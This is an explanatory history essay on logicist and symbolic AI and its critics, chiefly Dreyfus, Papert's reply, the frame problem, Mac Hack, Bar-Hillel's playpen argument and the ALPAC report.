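# The critics of logicist AI and how the field received them

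## What logicist AI set out to do

Artificial intelligence became a research field in the mid-1950s. From the late 1950s to the late 1980s, most of its researchers practiced what people now call symbolic AI. They tried to build intelligence out of explicit symbols, such as words, list entries or logical formulas, and explicit rules for manipulating them. Several critics thought this approach would fail. The best known are the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who had earlier written one of the field's most admired programs. They disagreed about a lot, but all three doubted that intelligence rests on knowledge that someone can write down in advance.

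Their target is often called "logicist AI", which causes some confusion because symbolic AI had two main strands. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who began working together at the RAND Corporation and continued at Carnegie Mellon University, built programs around heuristic search, which looks for a solution among many possible steps and uses rules of thumb to discard the unpromising ones. John McCarthy, at MIT and later at Stanford, wanted to write common-sense knowledge as sentences of formal logic and have a program deduce what to do. Only McCarthy's project is logicist in the strict sense, but writers often use the word for both strands, which the philosopher John Haugeland's 1985 label, "good old-fashioned AI", also covers. Dreyfus aimed mainly at Newell and Simon, and he published his first attack in 1965, four years before the fullest early statement of McCarthy's plan, so a defense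 of logic answers only part of his criticism.

### Symbols and search

Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw designed the Logic Theorist in 1955 and 1956 to prove theorems in symbolic logic. A systematic algorithm would generate every possible proof in order until it found the right one, which could take impractically long. The RAND report on the program, *The Logic Theory Machine*, said that it relied instead on heuristic methods similar to those that psychologists observe in human problem solvers. The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter two of *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to put mathematics on a logical footing. One of its proofs was more elegant than the printed one, according to a short history, *The Logic Theorist and its children*, but the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* evidently would not publish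 an article that listed a program as co-author.

The General Problem Solver followed in about 1957. Its designers wanted to separate the general method of solving problems from the facts of any one subject. They chose means-ends analysis, which compares the current state with the goal, finds a difference, and applies an operation that reduces it. Newell and Simon illustrated the idea in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their lecture for the 1975 Turing Award, with the equation AX + B = CX + D. The goal is an equation of the form X = E, so the CX on the right and the B on the left have to be removed. Subtracting both terms from each side gives (A − C)X = D − B, and dividing by A − C completes the solution without a wrong turn. Few problems can be solved so directly. If every step offers b options and the solution lies d steps away, there are b^d paths to consider, so ten options at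 each of ten steps give ten billion paths. On this view, intelligence is largely the ability to find a solution without examining most of them.

Many of the ideas in the General Problem Solver came from transcripts of people thinking aloud while solving problems, so the program was also a theory of human thought. Dreyfus attacked its claims about both machines and people, along with predictions that Simon made in 1957, such as that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

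Newell and Simon gave the claim its general form in the Turing lecture. A physical symbol system is a machine that holds physical patterns (symbols), combines them into larger structures (expressions), and runs processes that create, change, copy and destroy those structures. The physical symbol system hypothesis is that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." "Necessary" here means that anything with general intelligence, including people, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any physical symbol system, if large enough, can be organized to show general intelligence.

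A relation they called designation connects the symbols to the world. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. This is close to what the field usually means by representation, which is a state inside a system that stands for something outside it and that the system uses in its place. A robot that plans its route on a stored map, with its cameras off, is using a representation of the building. A robot that simply turns whenever its bumper touches a wall does not need such a map.

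Newell and Simon presented their hypothesis as an empirical generalization that could be false, and they were fairly candid about the evidence. After twenty years, few programs worked at an expert's level. The best-known exceptions were Arthur Samuel's checkers player and DENDRAL, a program for chemical analysis. Chess programs had reached the level of competent amateurs. Programs that had to see, understand speech or move a robot through real space were far below human performance. Although the lecture emphasized search, it also reported that chess grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches, and that much of their skill seems to come from recognizing patterns on the board, something like 50,000 of them. Newell and Simon treated these patterns as more stored symbols, but a critic could take the same finding as a sign that expertise is mostly something other than step-by-step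 reasoning.

### Common sense written as logic

McCarthy described his alternative in *Programs with Common Sense*, a paper he presented at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958 and published in the proceedings the next year. The paper proposed a program called the Advice Taker. In a progress report from MIT, McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, his closest colleague in AI there, described it as a system for instructing a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences. An ordinary program takes imperatives, which tell it what to do step by step. The Advice Taker was to accept statements of fact and work out what they implied for its task, so that a user could improve its behavior by telling it something instead of rewriting it. McCarthy's example was a man at his desk who wants to get to the airport. Given sentences about where the desk, the car and the airport are, and about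 when one can walk or drive, the program should deduce that he ought to walk to the car and drive to the airport. McCarthy was developing a language for symbolic expressions, partly to program the Advice Taker. This language became LISP, which was the main programming language of AI for decades.

The full plan came a decade later from McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. They divided intelligence into an epistemological part, which represents the world in a form from which the solutions to problems follow, and a heuristic part, which finds those solutions. They observed that most AI research so far had gone into the heuristic part, and they devoted their paper entirely to the epistemological part. To isolate it, they imagined a "Missouri program", named after the Show Me State. A person gives this program a step-by-step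 proof that some course of action will reach the goal, and the program checks each step and acts once the proof is complete. Because the program does no searching of its own, if it cannot get home from the office, the problem is in how the facts are written, and better search would not fix it.

The two strands criticized each other on this point. McCarthy and Hayes thought that the General Problem Solver forced many problems into a form so awkward that it could handle only small examples. Newell and Simon complained that researchers working on theorem-proving programs had resisted heuristics that nobody could prove complete, meaning guaranteed to find a proof if one exists. They said that these researchers' programs had then faced more possibilities than they could handle.

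McCarthy and Hayes thought a system that manipulates facts was the best bet for AI, but they knew they could be wrong. They wrote that we might be mistaken about our own minds and "may only think we use facts", and that something might behave intelligently without being organized this way inside.

### A block, a coat of paint and the frame problem

The formalism in which they placed the bet is the situation calculus. A situation is the state of the world at one moment. A fluent is anything whose value can differ from one situation to another, such as the position of a block. An action leads from one situation to the next, and the term result(a, s) names the situation that comes about when someone carries out action a in situation s. (The 1969 version also names the person who acts, which a small example can leave out.)

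Take a table with a cube and a slab on it. An effect axiom for moving one block onto another looks like this, where "clear" means that nothing is on top, ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then":

clear(x, s) ∧ clear(y, s) ∧ x ≠ y → on(x, y, result(move(x, y), s))

In the starting situation s0, the cube and the slab are both clear, they are different objects, and the cube is red. With the cube for x, the slab for y and s0 for s, the conditions hold, so the program can deduce that the cube is on the slab in the new situation, s1 = result(move(Cube, Slab), s0). This proves that the action achieves the goal, and the program can carry it out.

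Now ask what color the cube is in s1. Nothing in the axioms settles it. They would all be true in a world where lifting a block turns it green, and so no valid deduction from them can yield "red". The designer has to add a frame axiom, a sentence about what the action leaves alone:

color(z, c, s) → color(z, c, result(move(x, y), s))

Adding a second action requires more frame axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* uses the example of moving and painting blocks. Painting needs an effect axiom for the block's new color and a frame axiom stating that the block stays where it was. Each action also needs a frame axiom for the property it changes, because moving one block leaves the others in place and painting one leaves the others' colors unchanged. Nearly every pairing of an action with a property therefore needs a frame axiom, so A actions and F properties require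 about A × F of them. A modest household robot with 100 actions and 500 properties would need some 50,000 frame axioms. If each action changes three properties, only about 300 axioms are needed to describe the changes. Adding one more property means writing about a hundred more axioms, nearly all of them stating that an action leaves that property unchanged.

McCarthy and Hayes encountered the frame problem while formalizing a telephone call. One person looks up another's number, dials it, and should end up in conversation. They wrote down premises that seemed sufficient, but the conclusion did not follow, because nothing guaranteed that the caller still had a telephone after consulting the phone book, or that the other person was still at home. They revised the premises but called the revision "quite ad hoc". They named the general difficulty after the first remedy they suggested, which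 was to attach a set of fluents to a "frame", state which of them an action changes, and presume that the rest stay as they were.

That presumption is hard to express in classical logic, where a new premise can never cancel an old conclusion, because "nothing else changes" has an open-ended list of exceptions. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that moving a block does change its color if the block lands in a pot of paint. McCarthy and Hayes had a related problem with the phone call itself. The page might be torn out, the entry might be wrong, the line might be dead, and the list of possible obstacles is endless. They sketched an operator meaning "normally" for such cases but warned that the idea might prove useless. Researchers have since found workable ways to state the presumption, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the frame problem in this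 logical sense as more or less solved.

Philosophers, starting with Daniel Dennett in 1978, used the term "frame problem" for the broader question of how a reasoner knows what is relevant. Suppose a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard. It must update its record of where the cup is, and of where the spoon is if there was one in the cup, but it should not spend time on the room temperature or the date. Checking every belief after every movement is impractical for a robot that knows as much as a person does. Telling it to check only the relevant beliefs doesn't solve the problem, because it must still work out which ones are relevant, and that depends on the task. A robot making tea needs to know that the cup can now be filled, while one cleaning the cupboard needs to know that part of the shelf is now bare. Dreyfus saw a regress here, because the robot would need to pick out relevant features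 to recognize which context it was in.

One reply is that people overlook consequences too, as beginners at chess do, so a robot may stop looking for them early. The philosopher Jerry Fodor answered that this allows a cutoff without explaining where to put it. Fast retrieval does not help much either. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but someone must first think to search for those two words.

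There is disagreement about how closely the two problems are related. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, described the philosophical objections called "the frame problem" as "merely superficially related" to one another. That seems right, at least as a warning. We learn little about relevance from success with the logical problem, and a critic who cites "the frame problem" against AI should say which one they mean.

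### Why good researchers chose to formalize

Difficulties like these were plain by 1969, and they were part of what kept able people working on the project. Formalizing something means stating it so exactly that a proof or a program can use it without further interpretation, and the attempt keeps revealing things that ordinary description hides. McCarthy and Hayes wrote an axiom that if you have the key to a safe, are at the safe and perform the opening action, the safe is open. When they tried to write the same axiom for a combination safe, they got stuck because it is unclear what "having" the number 34125 would mean. They had to introduce a separate term for a person's idea of the combination, and to say that the person knows the combination when the idea and the real combination are equal. Although everyone can tell a key from a number, hardly anyone had needed to say how the difference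 affects a theory of ability. Dennett similarly called the frame problem a deep problem that generations of philosophers had failed to notice.

Formal work also offered proofs. McCarthy and Hayes wrote the instruction "walk 17 blocks south, turn right, and walk until you come to Chestnut Street" as a small program with two loops, and showed how to derive one sentence of logic from it. Proving that sentence proves that the walk ends and that John, the walker, is then at home. Researchers could also build on earlier work. McCarthy and Hayes's formalism could handle loops and the gathering of information, which McCarthy's 1963 version could not, and their paper devoted one part to open problems that a graduate student could take up. On the other side of the field, techniques such as means-ends analysis passed from program to program until every researcher used them.

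There were also programs that ran, and Newell and Simon called each new one an experiment that needed little work. A few runs and an inspection of the program were enough to show that a theorem prover had failed to limit the explosion of possibilities, so nobody had to build a hundred copies to find out. McCarthy and Hayes added a different kind of reason for understanding how a program's intelligence works. They thought that letting programs mutate and compete in a simulation of natural selection might produce artificial intelligence without anyone understanding it, but they called this dangerous, since a program whose intelligence its designer did not understand "might get out of control."

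The same standards made it easy to dismiss outsiders. McCarthy and Hayes held that a theory of knowledge "must be rejected as too vague" if no one could build a program on it, even in principle. Newell and Simon counted the lack of specific rival theories as evidence for their own, and remarked that the rivals in psychology were vague enough to absorb into the symbol system hypothesis without much trouble. A critic without a program could thus expect to be told either that the objection had no definite content or that symbolic AI already accommodated it.

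### Knowledge that its holder cannot state

This mattered most for one kind of objection, which two philosophers had prepared without having AI chiefly in mind. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how from knowing that. Someone can know how to tell a good joke without knowing any rules for it. Ryle also argued that if every intelligent act required consulting a rule first, the consulting would itself have to be intelligent and so require another rule. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called knowledge tacit when people show it in skilled performance but cannot state it as rules. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), giving the example that we can pick a face out of a crowd without being able to say how.

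McCarthy and Hayes conceded in passing that ordinary language is not adequate to express what people know about recognizing a particular face. They went on to causality, ability and knowledge, where sentences seemed more promising. The concession did not have to trouble them, because people may follow rules that they are unaware of and cannot state. A psychologist or a programmer could still find such a rule and write it down. Newell and Simon's research depended on that possibility, which Dreyfus denied.

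## How AI researchers answered Dreyfus

Newell and Simon objected to Dreyfus's first report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, before it was published. Dreyfus wrote it for the RAND Corporation, where Newell and Simon had begun their collaboration. He argued that AI programs kept stalling after early successes because people have abilities that no digital computer can have. According to the philosopher Philip Brey (2001), Dreyfus wrote the report in 1964, Newell and Simon criticized it vigorously, and RAND released it the next year over their objections. Their criticism may have delayed the release. Simon later dismissed Dreyfus's arguments as "garbage", according to Rose's (1985) magazine profile of Dreyfus, *The Black Knight of A.I.*

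In November 1966 RAND held a meeting of computer scientists, partly to discuss Dreyfus's report. Dreyfus (1972) quoted from what he called an "expurgated" transcript of the meeting in *What Computers Can't Do*, the book that grew out of the report. Speakers had called the report "sinister", "dishonest" and "hilariously funny". J. C. R. Licklider, then at IBM, tried to defend one of its conclusions, that researchers should work on cooperation between people and machines. Seymour Papert, a mathematician who helped lead AI research at MIT, objected even to this, saying "I protest vehemently against crediting Dreyfus with any good." Dreyfus chose these quotations, so they may make the meeting look worse than it was, but Papert soon wrote in much the same tone.

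Dreyfus taught philosophy at MIT at the time, so some of his targets were his colleagues. The best-known story about his treatment there is that AI researchers would not eat lunch with him. One witness was Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who openly rejected Dreyfus's positions but thought the other researchers were behaving childishly. *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* reproduces his recollection that he was the only person in the field who let himself be seen at lunch with Dreyfus, and that he wanted the others to know he disapproved. His account, one man's memory of an episode in which he behaved well, is decent evidence that people avoided Dreyfus but much weaker evidence of an organized boycott. In *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?*, Stager and Martinez attribute the refusals to "legend", though they accept the truth of the wider story,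 which Dreyfus's admirers have lately revived online.

### The game against Mac Hack

Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT's AI Lab who had played chess since childhood, began writing the chess program Mac Hack in November 1966. *MacHack VI*, a history from CASTAC, a group of anthropologists of technology, draws on interviews with him. Mac Hack played its first tournament in Boston in January 1967, over a phone line. A national master beat it in 55 moves, and it finished the weekend with four losses and a draw. Based on those games, the state chess federation eventually rated it at around 1200, the level of a strong social player. It entered another tournament in April and went on to reach a performance rating of 1820.

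Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play the program that year, and Dreyfus lost badly. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) recounts that SIGART, a newsletter for AI researchers, reprinted the game. The newsletter's only comment was a phrase from the 1965 report: "no chess program can play even amateur chess." Dreyfus complained that it had turned a statement of fact into a prediction. Simon replied that people "bitten by your sharp-toothed prose" were likely to bite back, and suggested that Dreyfus recover his sense of humor.

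Dreyfus was right about the wording. The full sentence begins with "Still" and points out that the world championship, which Simon had promised by 1967, was only two years away. It follows a remark by Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves that the existing programs all played mediocre chess. Other people attributed a stronger claim to Dreyfus. Afflictor's *No Computer Developed In The Intervening Years Has Failed To Play A Stupid Game* reproduces a magazine item from the period, whose writer listed Simon's predictions and summarized Dreyfus's paper as saying that computers "can't, and won't" fulfill them. Alvin Toffler, in his bestseller *Future Shock*, took Dreyfus to mean that no computer would ever play even amateur chess. CASTAC reports him as believing that a computer could not beat a human, "even a child". Dreyfus had actually written that a ten-year-old novice beat Newell, Shaw and Simon's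 program in 1960.

The complaint about misquotation doesn't clear Dreyfus completely. In the same report he classed chess as a "complex-formal" activity, one with exact rules but too many possibilities to check them all, and wrote that significant developments in that class "must await computers of an entirely different sort". That is a prediction about chess, even if the sentence in SIGART was not. Papert asked whether Mac Hack counted as a significant development. If it did, Dreyfus's method had misled him about where the limit was. If it did not, because the program was neither world champion nor thinking like a person, it was hard to see why he accused researchers who hoped for ordinary human competence of bordering on self-delusion.

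The game settled rather little. It showed that an ordinary digital computer could beat an adult who knew the rules and wanted to win, so the 1965 description of the state of the art was out of date. But Dreyfus was a weak opponent. He called himself "a rank amateur", Greenblatt remembered him as not particularly good, and the chess coach Ingram Braun, who annotated the moves in *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated*, judged him "simply a beginner". Beating a beginner does not show whether the program could go on to beat masters, or whether it chose its moves in anything like the way people do. Papert drew a fairly narrow conclusion that does follow from a single game. Dreyfus had been free to do many things that the program could not, and he had lost anyway, so one cannot infer that people will do a job better just because they are less restricted in how they do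 it.

Dreyfus's later comments on Mac Hack have held up less well than the sentence SIGART quoted. In 1972 he wrote that the program had lost all its tournament games in the past two years, that computers were at best "class C" amateurs, and that the program seemed to have reached saturation. (Its 1820 performance rating falls in Class A but reflects a limited run of games, so he may have been right about its usual strength.) He added that this was what one would expect given the limitations of digital computers, but digital computers have since beaten the world champion.

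### Papert's memo

Papert issued his reply at MIT in January 1968, with the subtitle "A Budget of Fallacies". It was a draft, marked not for distribution, with appendices still to come. Much of it is abuse. But Papert also read Dreyfus more closely than any other critic of the time, and he began by separating three claims that Dreyfus had run together:

- There is a limit in principle to what digital computers can do.
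- AI research has stagnated.
- The limit is near, not far beyond what programs can already do.

The separation matters because none of these claims implies the next. A distant limit would make no difference to anyone's research, and a field can stagnate for reasons unrelated to a limit. Papert listed several: nobody has had the right idea yet, nobody will pay for a hundred years of programmers' time, or too few talented people are working on the problem. Dreyfus had argued that the slow progress showed a limit was close, so he needed to rule these explanations out.

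Papert thought Dreyfus's argument for a limit in principle relied on an exaggerated view of human ability. Dreyfus had pointed out that anyone betting on a horse race might need to know that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just fought with the owner. He argued that a machine cannot check an endless list of such facts, and that if it leaves some out, it will sometimes do worse than an intelligent human. Papert replied that any human bettor will also sometimes do worse than another human, and he called Dreyfus's mistake the "superhuman human fallacy". The reply was sound in 1968, since Dreyfus had no evidence that people consider infinitely many facts.

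On stagnation, Papert complained that Dreyfus never said how to measure progress and relied almost entirely on early work collected in a 1963 anthology. His reply about an MIT robot was especially damaging. Dreyfus had mocked the robot for needing minutes to pick up a block. Papert explained that the team had deliberately chosen a slow electronic eye because it made programs easier to write and change, and that the time fell by a factor of ten while Dreyfus's article was in press. Papert's more general defense, a comparison of AI to aviation, was weaker. A metallurgist may make a fundamental contribution to aviation without being able to build or fly a plane, but researchers in a field that really was stuck could make the same argument. Apart from the improvement in chess, Papert gave outsiders in 1968 little evidence for telling the two cases apart.

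### The three strongest objections

Papert called it the "Unthinkable Fallacy" to declare a procedure impossible merely because one cannot think how to carry it out. Dreyfus had argued that a computer could not use context to settle the meanings of words, because the context is itself made of words whose meanings are unsettled. Papert answered with two equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Each unknown depends on the other, but adding the equations gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. Dreyfus had also complained that computers take too long to search enormous lists, as if a machine had to read a whole telephone directory to find one number. Programmers already had much faster methods, including methods that used alphabetical order.

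This objection was logically correct in 1968, and Papert could cite working programs in support. Adolfo Guzman's program, for instance, combined ambiguous clues from the corners and edges of a line drawing to work out which solid objects it showed. But the equations are an easier case than language, because someone has already written down both of them and guaranteed that nothing else is relevant. Dreyfus doubted that anyone could do this for an ordinary conversation, and Papert's argument did not resolve that doubt because it showed only that circularity alone is no obstacle.

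**Ability comes in degrees.** Dreyfus treated whether computers could play chess as a yes-or-no question, and Papert replied that some computers could play it to some extent. This was easy to check in 1968, because Mac Hack had ratings. Papert used the same point against Dreyfus's view that computers could handle checkers but not chess. Dreyfus had written that a checkers program can explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Papert put the average number of legal moves at about 7 in checkers and 30 in chess. Looking 20 moves ahead in checkers would then mean examining 7^20 sequences, or about 8 × 10^16. At a million sequences per second, choosing a single move would take around 2,500 years. So checkers programs also had to be selective or stop at a shallower depth, and the difference between the games was one of degree. However, nobody could tell from the ratings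 how far the improvement would continue, and Papert admitted that the success in checkers might owe something to special features of the game.

Papert asked whether programs that failed on the computers of the 1960s might succeed on machines with a thousand or a million times the capacity. He wrote that Dreyfus's theory of computation "takes account of no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'". This was a real omission, since Mac Hack played its first two tournaments in a 16K memory that the program almost filled. But nobody in 1968 could know how much size would help. On Papert's own figures, a machine a million times faster could look only about four steps further ahead in chess if it examined every move, because four more steps multiply the number of positions by 30^4, or 810,000. His objection was a good reason not to draw conclusions about all digital computers from a few small ones,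 but it gave no assurance that larger ones would succeed. We now know that greater depth did help a great deal in chess.

### What Papert did not answer

Papert's reply about the horse race does not address the more interesting half of Dreyfus's example. People do overlook relevant facts, but they also ignore countless irrelevant ones without first considering each of them. Explaining how they do this is the relevance version of the frame problem, and pointing out that people make mistakes does not solve it. Papert agreed that ambiguity was a serious practical problem and said that everyone knew this without Dreyfus. The programs he cited coped with it because their programmers had settled the context beforehand. Daniel Bobrow's program could "understand" a story about the ages of Jane and Mary because it treated every story as a description of an algebraic relationship.

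Papert also set aside whether programs worked the way people do, insisting that he was discussing only whether a program could do the same job, by any method. That is reasonable for an engineer, but Newell and Simon had offered the General Problem Solver as a theory of human thinking. Dreyfus's criticism of that theory could be correct even if all his doubts about machines were wrong. Papert also did not discuss Dreyfus's claim that intelligence requires a body, except to remark on whether a robot arm could move fast enough for ping-pong.

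Papert had a better answer on tacit knowledge. Dreyfus had argued that people can use a word like "game" without following any rule they could state. Papert imagined a sealed computer that sorts cubes into two stacks. Observers who cannot see its program can describe roughly how it decides, but never exactly. They might conclude, absurdly, that "computers cannot be simulated by programs." So people's inability to state the rule behind a skill does not show that no program could have the skill. This is a strong argument for computers in general, but it offers less support for building intelligence by writing down what people know, since the sealed machine uses the kind of criterion that observers fail to write down.

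Papert devoted his last chapter to defending Simon and others against charges of exaggeration, and some of his corrections are hard to dispute. Dreyfus had quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener's praise of chess programs but left out the next sentence, in which Wiener said that when they go wrong they "commit absurdities". He had also described a 1962 article by Simon as announcing a program that plays chess endings. By Papert's account, the article reported on rules that human subjects followed in the middle game. In his 1972 book, Dreyfus thanked Papert as one of the readers without whom it would have been "easier to dismiss". He also added a chapter on work from 1962 to 1967, which met one of Papert's main complaints. Yet the book still omits Wiener's sentence about absurdities, and its description of Simon's article is nearly unchanged.

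### Calmer replies

Anthony Oettinger, a Harvard computer scientist who had built an early Russian-English mechanical dictionary, wrote the preface to that book. He urged AI researchers to use what Dreyfus had got right and to correct him "gently but ever so firmly" where he was wrong. The English philosopher Bernard Williams came close to doing this when he reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in November 1973. But in a letter that the magazine printed in June 1974, Dreyfus accused Williams of being gullible about computers and of looking for a proof of impossibility that the book had explicitly disclaimed.

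The letter also states his diagnosis more clearly than anything Papert had to work with, and in a form that could be tested against new programs. Programs succeed, Dreyfus wrote, when the relevant data are limited to a few clearly specified alternatives, and they fail when the data can't be limited this way. In checkers, only the color and position of the pieces matter, not their size or temperature. A program at MIT could discuss a simulated world of toy blocks, but Eugene Charniak's attempt to write a program that understood a single episode in a children's story had failed, because a story involves owning, giving and wanting.

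Williams apologized for not having made the disclaimer clear, but he did not think it saved the argument. He still found it "very unclear" how much Dreyfus was trying to show, and some passages read as if Dreyfus did think programs could not work. Many of Dreyfus's arguments depend on how closely the parts of human culture are connected, and Williams asked again how these apply to intelligent animals and to programs that imitate them, a question he said Dreyfus had ignored. If an animal can have some intelligence without knowing about gifts or ownership, then perhaps a program can have a fragment of it too. In his letter, Dreyfus simply asserts that intelligence is not "a piecemeal affair". Williams's objection seems to be the best in the exchange, and it required no knowledge of programming.

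John McCarthy responded even more calmly in *Reply to Dreyfus's* (1986), a short note on an argument by Dreyfus and his brother Stuart. He accepted their history of the field as approximately correct. He agreed that the problem of common-sense knowledge was "indeed unsolved to this day", but said this was not enough to prove it unsolvable. Researchers had formulated the problem in the 1950s, and the idea of formal reasoning that can withdraw its conclusions had arrived only in the late 1970s. McCarthy allowed that intelligence might need processes other than logical inference, but asked for details. The brothers held that people recognize similarity between whole images directly, perhaps as a hologram does, without comparing features. McCarthy pointed out that they had not described this ability, and that it would have to match the parts of things as well as the wholes.

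Dreyfus later dropped the hologram idea, though for a different reason. Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the book's third edition, called it "somewhat vague and implausible" and noted that nobody had found anything like a hologram in the brain. He replaced it with neural networks, which learn from examples. He also called symbolic AI a "degenerating research program", one that begins with impressive results and then stalls when it meets problems that resist its methods, but he repeated that nobody had proved it impossible. In 1996, thirty years after the RAND meeting, *Artificial Intelligence*, a leading journal of the field, took the book seriously enough to publish five reviews of it and a response. McCarthy wrote one of the reviews, and Collins (1996), in *Embedded or embodied*, accepted the validity of Dreyfus's arguments and predictions but found three essential faults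 in the book.

### Whether a milder tone would have helped

Daniel Crevier, who wrote a history of AI, thought that time had confirmed some of Dreyfus's comments and that people might have acted on them sooner "had he formulated them less aggressively" (quoted in Douban's *Hubert Lederer Dreyfus*). Papert's response gives this some support. He spent a whole chapter on the personal accusations, and at the RAND meeting he rejected a conclusion because it came from Dreyfus, though Licklider found it reasonable. Dreyfus admitted that the first part of his 1972 book was accusatory, but defended it by arguing that AI papers were themselves closer to a debater's brief than to a scientific report.

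But it is unclear what researchers would have done sooner had they listened to Dreyfus. In the short run, he recommended cooperation between people and computers, which Licklider had been promoting since 1960. In the long run, he recommended a different kind of machine, which nobody knew how to build. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had suggested much the same thing. Dreyfus quotes him as saying that pattern recognition and translation might need a computer that works naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". Shannon was well respected and courteous, yet most AI researchers continued to work with symbols.

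The timing also counts against Crevier. Rose reports that many AI researchers had moved toward Dreyfus's view by 1985, and he puts the turning point at the failure of programs confined to small artificial worlds, such as the one with the toy blocks. Dreyfus was still ridiculing researchers at every opportunity, and they were still complaining about his hectoring. They changed their minds because their programs did not extend to the wider world, and they would probably have needed to see that for themselves even if he had been polite. But a milder Dreyfus might have received better criticism. McCarthy's brief note of 1986 identified a real gap in Dreyfus's account of similarity, and a reply like that would have helped him in 1965.

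## Critics with official or technical standing: Bar-Hillel, Lighthill and Weizenbaum

Dreyfus might have won a hearing with better credentials, though probably not with better manners. He was a philosopher who had written no programs and had no say over anyone's budget. Three critics of the same period had more technical or official standing. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, had worked on machine translation. James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, wrote at the request of the main funder of scientific research in British universities. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who had eaten lunch with Dreyfus, had written ELIZA, one of the most famous programs of the 1960s.

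### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel's talk *Mechanical Translation* (1952) opened the first conference on machine translation, at MIT. By the end of the decade he had turned against the field's main goal, translation that was both fully automatic and of high quality. He stressed that this goal was unreasonable in his *Report on the State of Machine Translation in the United States* (1959), written for the US Office of Naval Research. His best-known argument came a year later in an appendix to the published survey, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960).

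The argument depends on a very short story. Little John was looking for his toy box, and finally he found it. The box was in the pen. John was very happy.

"Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Any reader immediately picks the enclosure, because a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen. But the story doesn't give the sizes of these objects, and neither do dictionaries or grammars. A program that has only these sources lacks the fact it needs, however much of the surrounding text it examines. Many researchers had assumed that the surrounding text would be enough. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum started much of the research, had suggested that enough neighboring words would settle the meaning of any word. Bar-Hillel answered that this is true for intelligent readers, who also draw on their own knowledge.

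A second example shows how a cruder method fails. Suppose a program translates "pen" into French by checking which words occur near it. In "The pen was in the inkstand", the nearby "inkstand" correctly leads it to choose *plume*, a writing pen. In "The inkstand was in the pen", the program finds the same neighbor and wrongly chooses *plume* again.

When Bar-Hillel tried the argument on colleagues, their first reaction was to ask why nobody could give the machine this knowledge. He replied that it would then need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary, and he called the idea "utterly chimerical". People know infinitely many facts, in a sense. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. Nobody stores all of these facts, because people can infer each one when they need it. Bar-Hillel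 allowed that a machine might do the same, but said that there was no serious proposal for making it draw such inferences in the circumstances in which a person would. (McCarthy had presented the Advice Taker in 1958, but only as a plan.)

This is the weakest part of the argument, because if people manage without storing infinitely many facts, a machine might too. The real obstacle was that nobody in 1960 knew how to make a machine draw the right inference at the right moment, which is close to what philosophers later called the frame problem. That justified expecting no solution soon, but not Bar-Hillel's claim that no "existing or imaginable" program could settle the meaning of "pen". Papert later called this kind of claim the "Unthinkable Fallacy" when he found it in Dreyfus. Elsewhere in the appendix, Bar-Hillel claimed only that the goal was out of reach for the foreseeable future. Current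 programs translate the sentence correctly, so only this weaker claim is still defensible.

Bar-Hillel also explained why progress looked better than it was. Multiplying the choices for each word in a twenty-word Russian sentence might give tens of thousands of possible English renderings. Suppose a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three choices for each of the other four. Only 3^4, or 81, renderings remain, so the program seems to have removed nearly all the ambiguity. But a fifth of the words are still ambiguous, and they are the hard ones. He thought that existing methods left at least five or six words ambiguous in an average scientific sentence, and that the last few percent might be impossible to resolve with any amount of effort.

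Bar-Hillel admitted that he did not know how often sentences like the one about the pen occur, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. But as long as they occur sometimes, a translation service that promises human quality needs a person to correct the output. He thought that once researchers accepted this, they could stop waiting for full automation and build something useful. His main survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), describes commercial, partly mechanized translation as attainable in the near future.

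### ALPAC and the end of the money

Other researchers took the criticism seriously. In 1962 Bar-Hillel counted himself among "a small but apparently growing minority" who thought that machine translation had reached an impasse. Oettinger (1963), who later wrote the preface to Dreyfus's book, said that he agreed with the main outlines of Bar-Hillel's critique and that it was too well known to repeat.

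The US government agencies funding machine translation were worried by its slow progress, and in 1964 they set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC. Its report came out in November 1966, the same month as RAND's meeting about Dreyfus. The committee found that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much, and it saw no prospect of a useful system any time soon. These findings concerned whether machine translation was worth buying, so a sponsor could accept them without having a view on Bar-Hillel's playpen argument about why the output was poor.

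The committee did more than tell the government to stop. In its covering letter, ALPAC (1966) favored work on better human translation with suitable machine aids, which is close to what Bar-Hillel had recommended. It was also enthusiastic about using computers to study language, which it compared to particle physics. Earning My Turns' *These can be aptly compared with the challenges, problems, and insights* (2008), a blog post that takes its title from that comparison, recalls this forgotten part of the message.

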